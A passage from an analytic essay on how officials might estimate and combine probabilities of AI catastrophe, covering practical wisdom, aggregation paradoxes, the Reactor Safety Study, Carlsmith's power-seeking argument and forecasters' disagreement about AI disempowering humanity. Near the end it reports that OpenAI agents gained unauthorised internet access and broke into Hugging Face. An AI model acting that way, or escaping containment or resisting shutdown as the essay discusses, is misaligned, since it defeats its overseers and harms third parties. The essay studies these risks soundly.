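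Swartwood anticipated part of this objection. Firefighters have several goals, such as rescuing people, protecting property and keeping their colleagues safe, and must work out which comes first in a particular fire. Stichter (2020), in *Critical Reflection on a Flourishing Life*, replies that a firefighter who does this is balancing goals she already accepts, not asking whether firefighters need to save lives. Stichter reserves the word "wisdom" for the reflection by which people set and revise their goals, and he suspects that this takes several skills rather than one.

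AI companies make both kinds of decision. A manager who weighs a product's release date against its security is in the firefighter's position. Whether anyone should build superintelligence is a question about goals. A person could be excellent at the first kind of decision without having thought hard about the second. Stichter also says that revising ideas of justice or fairness is a task for communities, not just individuals. If so, one wise adviser could not settle for everyone what counts as a catastrophe. Ord's proposed "Long Reflection" would give the task of revising such ideas to humanity as a whole.

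Tiberius raises a related difficulty about whose values count. Her 2008 book *The Reflective Life* describes how a person can make decisions that are good from her own point of view. That standard is sensible for choosing a career, but a decision about AI affects billions of people with other points of view.

### Learning without feedback

In 2005 the philosopher Daniel Jacobson objected that wisdom is not a skill people could plausibly acquire. A chess player learns from losing after a bad move, but someone who makes a bad decision about how to live mostly learns how she feels about it and whether other people approve, and both reactions may only reflect the prejudices she grew up with. In his 2013 doctoral dissertation, *Cultivating Practical Wisdom*, Swartwood compares this to learning chess from the shouts of the audience.

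Swartwood rejects several easy answers to Jacobson. Learning from wise people would help, but it assumes that some people have already become wise. Making one's judgments consistent isn't enough. Swartwood imagines James, a young man who feels torn about giving money to beggars. After years of serving customers, James decides that people in general should rely on themselves more, and he stops feeling torn. His views are now more consistent, but they may be worse.

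Swartwood's own answer is that people can get feedback on how they reach decisions. Someone has a reason to reconsider, whatever she decided, if she realises that she looked only for evidence for her own side or that she holds a view only because her friends expect it.

But people may also be wrong about which ways of deciding are good. Swartwood imagines a woman whose culture uses astrology to predict whether marriages will last. She could become a more consistent astrologer. He replies that she could also ask which methods predict accurately, and then give up astrology.

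This reply works well for marriages, because the woman can wait and see which ones last. Nobody can compare methods of estimating AI catastrophe that way. People can spot some faults, such as errors in logic, without knowing the outcome. The official could learn from this kind of feedback that she had listened only to AI companies or only to campaigners, but not whether 1% or 10% is closer to the truth. Swartwood accepts that people also need to compare their judgments across similar cases, and very few cases are similar to this one.

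His account also gives a reason to distrust a leader's gut feeling about AI. He reports that people develop reliable intuition only where they get clear and accurate feedback. In areas without it, such as stock-picking and historical forecasting, simple rules usually do better than the unaided judgment of supposed experts. The official would have to deliberate slowly and recognize that her intuition is unreliable here.

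### Recognising and measuring wisdom

A government that wanted wise advisers would also need a way to identify them. We can identify chess experts by whether they win, but Swartwood concedes that there is arguably no reliable way to pick out wise people, though we can sometimes recognise a wise decision. Learners need luck to find a wise teacher unless they already have the standard they hope to learn. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* surveys more sceptical views. Some philosophers think there is nothing to know in morality, and others think that nobody is better placed than anyone else to know moral truths.

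But if good decisions depend partly on how people reach them, psychologists can grade the reasoning. In the 1980s Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin began to develop the Berlin wisdom paradigm, in which people think aloud about difficult situations, such as that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married immediately. Trained raters score the answers on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to deal with its problems, attention to a person's circumstances, tolerance of different values, and the handling of uncertainty. Someone who simply says that 15 is too young gets a low score. A better answer considers whether the girl might be terminally ill or live in a culture where early marriage is normal.

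Few people score highly. Average scores change little between the ages of about 25 and 75, so life experience alone is not enough. People nominated as wise did about as well as clinical psychologists, who do better than most other professionals. This is some evidence that a reputation for wisdom has some basis, though the psychologists' training may suit the test. Participants did much better if they first discussed the problem with someone they knew and then had time to reflect.

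Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, looks for similar qualities, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and looking for compromise. In a 2013 study, he and his colleagues found that Americans who reasoned this way were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and were less likely to die in the following years. Intelligence did not predict well-being. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that wise reasoning makes people happier or healthier.

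None of these results shows that people with high scores make accurate predictions. In an earlier study, Grossmann's team asked people how conflicts described in newspaper stories would develop. Older people scored higher than younger ones, but the researchers graded their reasoning, not the accuracy of their predictions. A high score may therefore be a reason to trust someone to run a fair discussion of AI risk, but it is hardly a reason to adopt her estimate of its probability. Both groups of psychologists also give higher scores to people who acknowledge uncertainty, but an adviser who does this well might still be no help to a government that has to choose.

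Swartwood and Tiberius add that researchers must decide what wisdom is before they can measure it, and that no experiment can make that decision. Asking the public doesn't settle the question either, because whole cultures have approved of slavery. Swartwood and Tiberius propose starting from what ordinary people mean by wisdom and revising that idea using psychology and philosophy until it is realistic and worth aiming for. Psychologists have tried to agree on a "common wisdom model", but Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Type of Contextual Integrative Thinking*, disagree with parts of it and defend Aristotle's concept.

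### Wisdom about unfamiliar things

Even a person who is wise about family and friendship may not be wise about AI. Driver (2013) argues in *Moral expertise* that moral expertise, like other expertise, is specific to a domain. Grossmann's work also suggests that wise reasoning depends on the situation. He and Ethan Kross found that people reasoned more wisely about a friend whose partner had been unfaithful than about the same problem in their own relationship. The difference disappeared when they imagined their own case from an outsider's point of view. Human extinction would affect everyone, but people whose money or career depends on AI might still benefit from imagining how an outsider would see the question.

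Rosalind Hursthouse, a philosopher whose work Stichter discusses, gives an example that shows why good values aren't enough. A child is being swept down a fast river. A well-meaning person jumps in at once and can't catch up. A wise person runs along the bank until she is well ahead of the child and only then jumps in, which requires knowing something about rivers. A wise person who knew nothing about AI might be like the first rescuer and support a measure that sounds protective but makes the danger worse.

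Swartwood and Tiberius accept that living well requires some factual knowledge, though most people can do so without knowing relativity theory or how plastics form. Someone who makes decisions about AI needs to know more about it than most people do. She can ask specialists, but she must then combine their answers, which is the skill integrators claim to have. If the specialists disagree, as LeCun and Hinton do about the threat from AI, she is in much the same position as any other layperson, though her wisdom may make her slower to assume that the side she prefers is right.

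## Whether specialists' answers can be combined into one

An official who consults a specialist on every component still needs a rule for combining their answers into one probability. Multiplying the answers works only if each specialist takes the other components into account, and specialists who stay within their own fields don't do that.

### Two safeguards and a common cause

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two safeguards, alignment and containment, both fail. Containment means keeping a misaligned system from acting outside its developer's control. Suppose also there is a 50% chance that society is competent, meaning that companies and governments heed warnings and pay for precautions. Once we know whether society is competent, learning that one safeguard failed doesn't change the probability that the other fails.

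| | If society is competent (50%) | If it is not (50%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Containment fails | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Both fail | 1% | 49% | 25% |

An alignment specialist who allows for both competent and incompetent societies will correctly estimate a 40% chance that alignment fails, and a containment specialist will correctly estimate the same for containment. Multiplying their answers gives a 16% chance that both fail, but the true probability is 25%, because an incompetent society tends to lose both safeguards at once. The relative error grows as safeguards are added. With five similar safeguards, multiplication gives about a 1% chance that all of them fail, while the true probability is about 8%.

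If two specialists each estimate a 40% chance that a different safeguard will fail, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0%, if the safeguards never fail together, to 40%, if they always do. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the failures depend on each other.

Dependence can also make the product too high. Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, imagine two panels of experts, each studying one of two conditions that together expose the public to poisoned food. Each panel sees only the data on its own condition from 100 samples and puts that condition's probability at 50%. The product is 25%, but anyone who saw the data on both conditions would put the joint probability at about 5%, because the two rarely occurred together. Something similar would happen with AI if alignment failures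 frightened companies into improving containment.

Asking for conditional probabilities gives the right total. In the example, the probability that containment fails given that alignment has failed is 62.5%, and multiplying this by the 40% probability that alignment fails gives 25%. But to arrive at 62.5%, the containment specialist has to work out how a failure of alignment changes the probability that society is competent, which falls from 50% to 12.5%.

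That step depends on why alignment fails, which is not her subject. Suppose she thinks alignment is so hard that competent and incompetent societies fail at it equally often, 40% of the time. She would then learn nothing about society from its failure, and would answer 40%. Two containment specialists who agree on everything about containment can differ as much as 40% and 62.5% because each has assumed, perhaps without noticing, a different view of why alignment fails.

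### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some writers think that multiplying a long list of conditional probabilities misleads people even when one person supplies them all. Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance at 2%. Six stages with a probability of about 52% each give 2%, so no single estimate has to look extreme.

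*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint, that people don't really imagine the earlier stages coming true. He suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had already won the early contests and so had proved more popular than Silver believed. Popularity plays the same part here as competence in the example of the two safeguards.

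People also avoid high probabilities because they have learned that overconfidence is a common error. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses an example from late March 2016, when prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without the market, a forecaster might have thought both figures too high. Anyone who refuses to use such high figures can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

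The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the fallacy is in the numbers people put into it. Trump's victory is weak evidence that Silver's 2% estimate was bad, because events with that probability happen about one time in fifty. Yudkowsky admitted that he made the criticism too late for it to count as a prediction.

Carlsmith had warned readers about both errors, and his format does not force a low answer. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed his report, assigned the same six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He and Carlsmith gave the same probabilities for the first and last premises, so the sixfold difference between their totals comes from the middle four.

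### Splitting the risk another way

Lifland still thought the format pushed people towards low estimates. Carlsmith asks about the steps to a catastrophe, so readers tend to picture a particular AI system, or group of systems, and ask whether it would succeed in disempowering humanity. But safety requires that no company or government ever deploys one that would. Soares had made a related objection, that it was more natural to treat the risk as a set of alternatives, any of which could lead to disaster, than as a series of steps that must all happen.

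Lifland compares the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for a position from which they are very likely to win. For AI, such a position might be one in which the leading developers have agreed to slow down, less dangerous AI systems help detect dangerous ones, and researchers have made a lot of progress on alignment. He would ask how likely people are to reach such a position.

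The choice between listing what must go wrong for catastrophe and what must go right for safety matters because reluctance to give high probabilities can lower or raise the estimate of catastrophe. Suppose a cautious person gives 65% to everything. She will put catastrophe at about 8% if it requires six things to go wrong, but if safety requires six things to go right, she will put safety at about 8% and catastrophe at about 92%.

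Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good outcome is too broad a task, because it would include people misusing aligned AI, mediocre but not catastrophic futures, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which no one deploys a system that disempowers humanity, and said his report could have stressed this more. Lifland accepted that other dangers were outside the report's scope, but thought one still had to ask which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

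Their positions are close by this point, and using both framings, as Lifland suggests, gives a useful test. A person's probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and her probability that they will not must add up to 100%. If she estimates each from its own list of steps and gets 8% and 8%, at least one estimate is wrong.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how small overestimates of the probabilities of many separate routes can also produce a large overestimate of the total. Someone who lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each 5%, because 0.5% sounds overconfident, gets a total of about 40%. If she gave each 0.5%, the total would be about 5%.

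### The liberal paradox

A group could combine its specialists' answers without arithmetic by letting each specialist settle the claims in her own field and accepting whatever follows from those claims. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) prove that this can lead a group to contradict itself even if every member is consistent. Their example is a committee on global warming, but the same problem can arise with questions about AI.

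Suppose a committee has two members. A is an expert on AI development, and B is an expert on computer security.

| | Misaligned AI is built | If it is built, humans lose control | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| B | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Committee | Accepts, on A's authority | Accepts, on B's authority | Rejects, unanimously |

A thinks people will build misaligned AI but keep control of it. B thinks nobody will build it, but that humans would lose control if someone did. Each view is consistent, but the committee's position is not, because it accepts that misaligned AI will be built and that humans will lose control if it is, yet denies that humans will lose control.

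Dietrich and List prove that a group will contradict itself for some combination of its members' views if it allows them to hold any consistent set of views, gives at least two of them the final word on at least one claim each, and accepts every claim on which they all agree. The theorem applies when the claims on the group's agenda are connected, meaning that positions on any two can conflict once the group has settled some of the others. It also holds for panels of experts in place of individuals, even if a panel has the final word only when its members are unanimous. The result is named after the economist Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, his 1970 proof that letting people decide their own private affairs can conflict with respecting preferences everyone shares.

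Groups can escape the contradiction in several ways:

- At least one member can defer to the others on their subjects. If A accepts B's view of computer security, she has to conclude that humans will lose control, and the committee is no longer unanimous.
- At least one member can stay agnostic about the others' subjects. A would then say only that people will build misaligned AI, and would have no opinion on whether humans lose control.
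- The group can give people the final word only on claims that have no bearing on one another. Dietrich and List think such cases are rare in practice.
- The group can overrule a unanimous view, or overrule an expert when her view conflicts with one.

Staying agnostic is close to Ballantyne's advice that experts answer only questions within their own fields. It removes the contradiction, but A then has no answer for an official who asks about the whole question.

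The contradiction is less stark when experts give probabilities, but the difficulty remains. Suppose A, an expert on whether people will build misaligned AI, gives that a 90% chance and gives a 10% chance that humans would then lose control. B, an expert on whether humans would lose control, gives 10% and 90%. Each puts loss of control at 9%, but a committee that uses each expert's figure on her own subject will put it at 81%.

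Dietrich and List say that for factual claims, the choice between expert authority and unanimity depends on which gets closer to the truth. If A knows nothing about computer security, her 10% is a layperson's guess, and 81% may well be the better estimate. But A may have given 10% because the misaligned systems she expects are too weak to escape, while B was thinking of much stronger ones. In that case, the 81% doesn't apply to either kind of system. The committee can find this out only by asking the two experts why they disagree.

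### Panels that feed one model

Smith and his co-authors worked out when separate panels can contribute to one model without anyone mastering every field. Their two motivating problems were food poverty in Warwickshire, England, and managing nuclear accidents in Europe. After Chernobyl in 1986, European institutes built a system called RODOS, which linked models of how radioactive material escapes, spreads and harms people. Each model passed only its average forecast to the next, so the system ignored most of the uncertainty.

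Smith and his co-authors propose that everyone first agree on which policies to compare, which kinds of outcome matter, and which variables depend on which others. Each panel would then give probabilities for its own part of the problem, conditional on the parts that affect it.

Smith and colleagues prove that the combined result is coherent, and that each panel can go on updating its own part independently, if four further conditions hold:

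- Shared evidence, together with each panel's own evidence about its subject, includes everything relevant that the system admits.
- A panel's own evidence reveals nothing about the other panels' subjects.
- No panel has used evidence that another panel would also need for its own subject.
- Given the shared evidence, learning the truth about one panel's subject would not change anyone's beliefs about another's.

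In the example of the two safeguards, the official can appoint a third panel to estimate whether society is competent. The alignment and containment panels each report a 10% chance that their safeguard fails if society is competent and a 70% chance if it isn't. The official combines these figures with the third panel's 50% chance that society is competent and gets a 25% chance that both safeguards fail. No panel has to adopt a view of another field, because a separate panel estimates the common cause.

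Researchers have developed the method further. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) describes a system in which each panel defers to the others on their subjects, which is also one of Dietrich and List's solutions. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) shows that panels often need to pass on only a few summary figures, so a computer can compare policies almost instantly, even when the system is huge.

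The question of AI catastrophe doesn't currently meet the conditions for combining specialists' answers. Agreeing on a list of policies would be the easiest part. Agreeing on what outcomes matter would be harder, because people dispute whether a permanent ban on AI would itself be a catastrophe. However, Smith and his co-authors require agreement only on a family of possible values, which governments could weigh differently.

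Agreeing on a structure is a much bigger obstacle. Carlsmith links six premises in a chain, Soares sees many alternative routes to catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put the spread of AI through the economy at the centre. The official in the example could appoint a panel on society's competence only because she already knew that competence was the common cause. Models that join climate science to economics show that people can agree on a structure for some composite questions, but researchers on AI catastrophe have not yet agreed on one.

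Specialists' answers can also be hard to combine because some evidence prevents panels from updating separately. Suppose one panel studies alignment, another studies containment, and a year passes without any AI system escaping. Alignment or containment may be the reason, and outsiders often can't tell which. If the alignment panel then discovers that alignment is worse than it thought, the year without escapes becomes stronger evidence that containment works, so the containment panel has to revise its estimate too. Smith and his co-authors show the same effect with food poisoning, when researchers count only the people who were poisoned.

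The last condition fails when panels share an unknown. Suppose neither safeguard panel knows how capable future AI systems will be. In an incompetent society, each safeguard fails 50% of the time if the systems are weaker and 90% if they are stronger, and the two cases are equally likely. Each panel correctly reports an average of 70%. Multiplying their answers gives a 49% chance that both safeguards fail in that society, though the true chance is 53%. This error is small, but it would grow with the number of panels that share the unknown.

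The scheme keeps its panels separate partly by excluding some evidence. Smith and his co-authors would leave out an unpublished study of radiation victims, even if the relevant panel found it compelling, because the decision-makers couldn't defend relying on it. They accept that the results will be conservative. A similar rule for AI would exclude many of the arguments that make people worry about catastrophe, so the scheme is better suited to narrower questions, such as which of several security rules would prevent the most escapes.

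### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers once tried to calculate the probability of a disaster that had never happened by combining the probabilities of its parts. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated how often the core of a commercial nuclear reactor would melt. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, a government official, directed the three-year, $3 million project, according to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission history. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that another official wondered beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

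The study's engineers drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and show what could happen next, and fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to its possible causes. They estimated a probability for each part, using judgment where there were no records, and combined the probabilities.

In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Its seven members included critics and defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and recommended wider use of it, but criticised how the engineers had handled failures with a common cause.

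Their most striking example concerns control rods, which operators insert into a reactor to shut it down. The study's engineers needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail about once in a trillion attempts. If instead 1% of single failures had a cause that disabled all three, the figure would be one in a million. The engineers had no good way to choose between the two figures, so they took the geometric mean, one in a billion.

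Lewis and his co-authors wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two figures would have been about 500 times higher. They thought the lower figure absurd and preferred an analysis that started from experience. After inspectors in Germany found the emergency shutdown system of an American-designed reactor out of order, NRC staff estimated a failure rate four to five times higher than the study's.

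A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 had already shown that a single cause can disable safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Seven of the eleven relief valves that kept the pressure down failed early, and the last four failed after five and a half hours. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. The study did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents.

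An appendix to the study analysed the fire and repeated the mistake on a smaller scale. The last four valves drew on the same air supply, and they failed because operators kept using them until it ran out. The appendix treated their failure as a matter of chance and calculated a 63% probability that they would have failed sooner.

Lewis and colleagues couldn't say whether the study's overall probabilities were too high or too low. It neglected some common-cause failures, but it also gave too little credit to people's ability to improvise, as workers had done at Browns Ferry. They were sure that it had "greatly understated" its margin of error, which it gave as a factor of five. Lewis repeated on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the stated uncertainty was the only thing he was sure was wrong. A rival assessment, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee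 Review*, concluded that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

In January 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary, the part that most politicians and journalists had read. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, after a valve stuck open and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. The study's account of how accidents happen proved more useful than its overall estimate of risk. It had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and his co-authors had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to this finding.

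People estimating the probability of AI catastrophe have less evidence than the study's engineers, who had the reactors' designs and failure records for many of the parts. Lewis and his co-authors accepted expert judgment about individual steps, but expected very large errors where nobody had relevant experience, and nobody has experience with AI systems that could disempower humanity. When there is too little data, they advised giving bounds instead of a single number and carrying the uncertainty through to the final estimate. An official who knew only that two safeguards each fail 40% of the time, and that their failures tend to go together, would report a probability between 16% and 40% that both fail.

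## How much one part, or one specialist's objection, should count

An official who has a probability for the whole question will keep meeting specialists who dispute one part of it. Suppose she starts from Carlsmith's 5.1%, and an alignment researcher tells her that the third premise, about how hard it is to build safe systems, should get 10% instead of 40%. She has to work out how far to lower the 5.1%.

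### One link in a chain

Carlsmith's total is the product of the probabilities of his premises, so changing one of them changes the total in the same proportion. If a specialist's objection leads us to cut the third to a quarter of its value, the total falls from 5.1% to 1.3%. The same proportional cut to any other premise, such as lowering the fifth from 40% to 10%, would have the same effect.

This calculation gives full weight to the researcher's figure. If the official thinks the researcher and Carlsmith are equally likely to be right, she can average their figures, which puts the premise at 25% and the total at 3.2%.

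It also leaves out every other route to catastrophe. Suppose a dictator might use obedient AI systems to hold power permanently, and the official gives this a 4% chance, independent of Carlsmith's route. The chance of a catastrophe by at least one of the routes is then

1 − (1 − 0.051) × (1 − 0.04) = 8.9%

| | Third premise | Carlsmith's route | With a separate 4% route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official ignores the researcher | 40% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
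| Official trusts him halfway | 25% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Official trusts him completely | 10% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

The researcher's objection cuts the probability of Carlsmith's route by three quarters, but the total probability by only about two fifths. No objection to that route can bring the total below 4%.

The 4% stays fixed only because the official treated the two routes as independent. If alignment turns out to be easy, the dictator's systems are more likely to obey him, so his route becomes more likely. Other routes would become less likely, along with Carlsmith's. If the second route also needed alignment to be hard, and fell from 4% to 1%, the total would drop from 8.9% to 2.3%. An objection therefore counts for more when several routes depend on the part it concerns.

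An objection can also raise the overall probability, by an amount that depends on the premise. Carlsmith gives the sixth premise 95%, so making it certain would raise his overall estimate only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Making the third premise certain would raise it to 12.8%, and making both the third and the fifth certain would raise it to 32%. A pessimist has to raise the probabilities of several premises before catastrophe becomes likely.

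Several small objections can also lower the total as much as one large one. If six specialists each persuade the official to cut one premise by a fifth, the total falls to 1.3%, the same as when the alignment researcher cut one premise to a quarter. Each of the six would think her correction modest. If they all had the same reason, such as a belief that governments will heed warnings, the official would be counting it six times.

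### Disputing a premise and disputing an argument for it

Specialists often dispute an argument for a premise rather than the premise itself. For example, if Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorems is right, the theorems don't support the third premise, but that is not evidence that the premise is false. Suppose the official gave the premise 40% partly because of the theorems, and would have given it 35% without them. If she accepts all of Thorstad's criticism, she goes back to 35%, and her total falls from 5.1% to 4.5%. If the theorems never influenced her estimate, his criticism gives her no reason to change it.

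An alignment researcher who showed that ordinary training reliably produces systems without dangerous aims would be disputing the premise itself, and could bring its probability close to zero.

LeCun's claim that the design behind today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence lies between these cases. Carlsmith's first premise covers APS systems of any design, so if LeCun is right, the official should subtract only the chance that language models would have produced APS systems by 2070 and nothing else would have. If she puts that chance at 30%, the probability of the first premise falls from 65% to 35%, and the total to 2.8%. If she expects researchers to find a replacement quickly and puts it at 5%, the total falls only to 4.7%.

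A forecaster should check whether her estimate already reflects a specialist's objection. If she went from 50% to 40% after reading a critic's paper, she has no reason to go lower when she hears him repeat the objection on the radio.

### The superforecasters' six figures

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave a probability for each of his premises, so we can see where they disagreed with him. Twenty-one of them worked alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them and they could challenge one another and revise their answers. They had a final chance to update in May 2023.

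| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
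| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six figures multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Their own figure for the whole | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises of his argument. Their probabilities for these multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. But they gave the fourth premise a much lower probability than he did, so their figures imply a 10% chance that misaligned AI systems will do over $1 trillion of damage by 2070, close to the 14% that his imply. The two sides disagree much more about what would follow such damage. Carlsmith thinks there is a 40% chance that it grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the superforecasters think the chance is 5%.

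Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with the superforecasters' 5% for the same premise lowers his total from 5.1% to 0.6%. Replacing any other single figure of his with theirs would not take the total below about 2%. Replacing their 5% with his 40% raises their product from 0.2% to 1.7%, which is still well short of his total because they also gave much lower figures to the fourth and sixth premises.

Carlsmith was even less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on the sixth premise, because the gap between his estimate and theirs is largely about philosophy, not prediction. A good record of forecasting elections and oil prices is no evidence of good judgment about whether a world that people no longer control has lost most of its value.

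The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. In September 2022 their estimates ranged from 0.001% to 100% for the fourth premise and from 0% to 70% for the fifth. One put the overall probability at 15%, and several put it near zero.

### Why their parts don't multiply to their whole

The superforecasters gave 1% for the whole question in May 2023, five times the product of their figures for the premises. Nobody calculated the 1% by multiplying. It is the median of the figures that individual forecasters gave for the whole question, just as the 5% for disempowerment is the median for that premise. Medians of the parts need not multiply to the median of the whole, even when every forecaster multiplies correctly. Here is a case with two premises and three forecasters:

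| | Premise A | Premise B | Forecaster's own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Ben | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Cleo | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 8% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 1%, although two of the three forecasters believe 8%.

Some forecasters gave an overall probability far from the product of their probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Most of the 21 in the first round did not, but one gave 15% overall when the product was 0.4%, and another gave 5% when it was less than 0.01%. They may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe outside the premises, or they may have judged the overall probability directly and found the product too low. The survey included a warning about the multiple-stage fallacy and a question about whether their product differed from a direct estimate.

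The product of the medians for the parts can be higher or lower than the median for the whole. In September 2022 the superforecasters' product was 0.9%, three times their median for the whole. By May 2023 the product had fallen to 0.2%, which alone would suggest they had become less worried, but their median for the whole had risen to 1%. New members had joined the group by then, so neither change shows the effect of discussion alone.

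The 1% is the official's better guide to what the superforecasters believe about the whole, because that is the question they were answering. Their figures for the premises better show where they disagree with Carlsmith. But she can't change one median and multiply again to learn how the group would respond to a new objection.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people, half of them concerned about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and half sceptical.

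The concerned group were specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The institute looked for people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how far specialists and superforecasters disagree in general.

Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and by video call, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group moved towards the other by a fifth of its starting figure, but many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason.

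The groups understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The result is also not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about a third of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief on either side, about a quarter reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

The main task was to find cruxes that people could check, usually by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair by about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

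The percentage by which the gap between two people's estimates closes can understate how much a sceptic has changed her mind. If her estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, the gap between her and someone at 20% would close by only about 5%. That rise would be decisive for an official who thinks a safety measure is worthwhile when the probability is above 1%.

The two groups also needed different evidence to change their minds. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often debate, were not strong cruxes for either group. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

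The institute suggested a general reason why no single crux settled much of the disagreement. If one question could settle most of it, people would probably disagree less already. This is a reason to doubt that one part decides the whole question, at least among parts that anyone can check within a few years. McCaslin and colleagues later searched more systematically. They collected 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, and scored each by how much a person would learn from its answer about the risk of extinction.

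The groups gave similar answers to some longer-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics' median was 30%, and the concerned group's 40%, for the probability that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

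They differed on how quickly that harm might come. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

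These differences came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A specialist's finding about one component is unlikely to settle a disagreement based on such assumptions.

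### What has happened near the main crux

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face. This came close to the main crux, and the sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. But the crux concerned AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, and a system can break into a company without doing either.

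Much also depends on the exact test. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found some of its definitions confusing. The reader thought one criterion was much harder than the others for leading models that need specialised hardware, and that humans would need a team of engineers to meet it. If an AI system passed a harder test, that would be stronger evidence, but a sceptic could also go longer without changing their mind after events like the one in July.

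If testers have found no such abilities by 2030, despite years of progress, the concerned group should become less worried. By then, the short-term forecasts will also show which group understood AI better over a few years. The institute leaves open how much that should affect trust in that group's estimate for 2100.

### Economists on the effects of capable AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) measured the sources of disagreement about a different question, the future of the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

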